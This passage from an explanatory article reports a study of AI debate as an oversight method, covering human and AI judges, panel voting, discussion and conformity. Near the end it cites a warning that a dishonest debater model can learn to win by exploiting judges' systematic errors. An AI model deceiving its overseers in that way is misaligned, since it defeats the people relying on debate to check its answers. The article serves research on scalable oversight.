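| Switched from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57, 73 | 58, 68 |

The adviser changed many minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it raised confidence the most. Debate corrected nearly five people for each one it misled. The resulting improvement of 16 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests), though with 92 people, the true effect could plausibly be from about 7 to 26 points.

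The final accuracy is less impressive than the improvement. Random guessing would give 50% on average, and 92 guesses would include at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower than the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. After the sessions, the two groups were 9 points apart, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

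Most of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong general idea about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement after the debate. A third group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They got 58% right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them. The questions also had short factual answers, so the study shows how people judge unfamiliar facts, but not whether they could judge a research paper or a large piece of software.

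AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and three other commercial models didn't change significantly. These models probably had many of the facts already, so debate could add little. A small open model, Gemma, fell from 72% to 48%, mostly because it tended to pick whichever argument came first. So a developer can't assume that a method that helps human judges will also help the AI judges that replace them.

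### Voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues also tested panels, which earlier debate experiments had not done. To study voting, they grouped people who had read the same debate in separate sessions into 72 panels of three afterward. Panel majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges in the study.

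Weighting by confidence made only a small difference. After the debate, the weighted vote was right for 47 panels and the simple majority for 45. With so few panels, the 65.3% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Voting itself seems to have helped about as much as it would if the voters were independent. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. A majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the panels achieved. The comparison is rough because only two-thirds of those people ended up in a panel.

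People's confidence did help predict whether they were right. Those who rated it 75 or higher after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. A developer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but a strict threshold would leave the expert with most of the work. Only 28% of verdicts had a confidence of 85 or higher, and 75% of those were right.

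### Does discussion add anything?

In another experiment, 127 people read a debate, chose a statement and then discussed it in an online chat. Each room had two to four participants and a coordinator, who encouraged everyone to contribute and ended the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. Before the discussion, 80 of the 127 had the right answer, and afterward 79 did, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

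This suggests that discussion can make people more certain, and perhaps more likely to agree, without making them more accurate. In Stiennon and colleagues' labeling project, researchers who discussed hard cases agreed far more often, but that may not mean their labels were more accurate. When 105 other participants each discussed a debate with two AI models that took opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance.

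A well-known earlier experiment had a very different result. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked an audience of more than 5,000 people questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. Averaging the answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging the thousands of individual answers, even though the groups talked for only about a minute.

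Several differences could explain the conflict:

- **What people could tell each other.** Someone in the audience might remember the height of a nearby building, and someone else might know how many floors the tower would have. Carro and colleagues' participants had all just read the same debate on a subject few of them knew about.
- **The kind of answer.** A group can discard a wild guess at a height and settle on a number in between. There is nothing in between two opposing statements, so a group that moves at all moves toward one side.
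- **What the researchers measured.** Navajas and colleagues averaged the answers of separate groups, whose mistakes could partly cancel out. Carro and colleagues scored each person after the discussion and didn't combine the rooms.

Discussion therefore looks most useful when people hold different pieces of the relevant information, and when the developer runs several separate groups and pools their answers. Members of a single group, however large, can persuade each other of the same mistake. Panels that deliberate about values are different because their purpose is to form a considered opinion, and there may be no correct answer.

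### When the minority is right

Carro and colleagues examined conformity more closely in panels of AI judges. They instructed some judges to start with a correct general belief about the subject and others with a mistaken one, so that either side could be in the majority. Some panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others combined models from different companies with different invented backgrounds. The table shows how often judges who were outvoted after the debate changed their answer during the discussion.

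| Panel | Outvoted judges who were right | Outvoted judges who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the identical panels, judges who were right gave in to the others more often than judges who were wrong. If that pattern is real, discussion among similar judges spreads errors. But the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it may not apply to people, whose discussions the researchers didn't analyze in this way. In the mixed panels, judges who were wrong gave in more often. The contrast between identical and mixed panels was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three.

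Discussion improved the accuracy of the seven-judge mixed panels from 58% to 64%, while the panels of identical judges got slightly worse. Judges in the mixed panels differed in both their models and their invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any method, as one would expect if the judges share most of their errors.

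Requiring three identical judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because the researchers marked panels that never agreed (4% of them) as wrong. Even allowing for this, requiring agreement did not improve accuracy.

Voudouris and colleagues had warned earlier in 2026 that a dishonest debater can learn to win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. They suggested varied juries as a possible defense, though they noted that a jury whose members share a bias offers little protection. The results for AI panels fit that warning, but nobody has yet tested a jury against debaters trained to exploit it. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study argued for assigned sides and had no training against these judges.

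Until someone runs that test, a developer who wants raters to discuss hard cases can easily record each rater's verdict and confidence before the discussion starts. If the discussion changes the majority's verdict, the developer can send the item to an expert and learn over time whether discussion more often corrects raters' mistakes or causes them.
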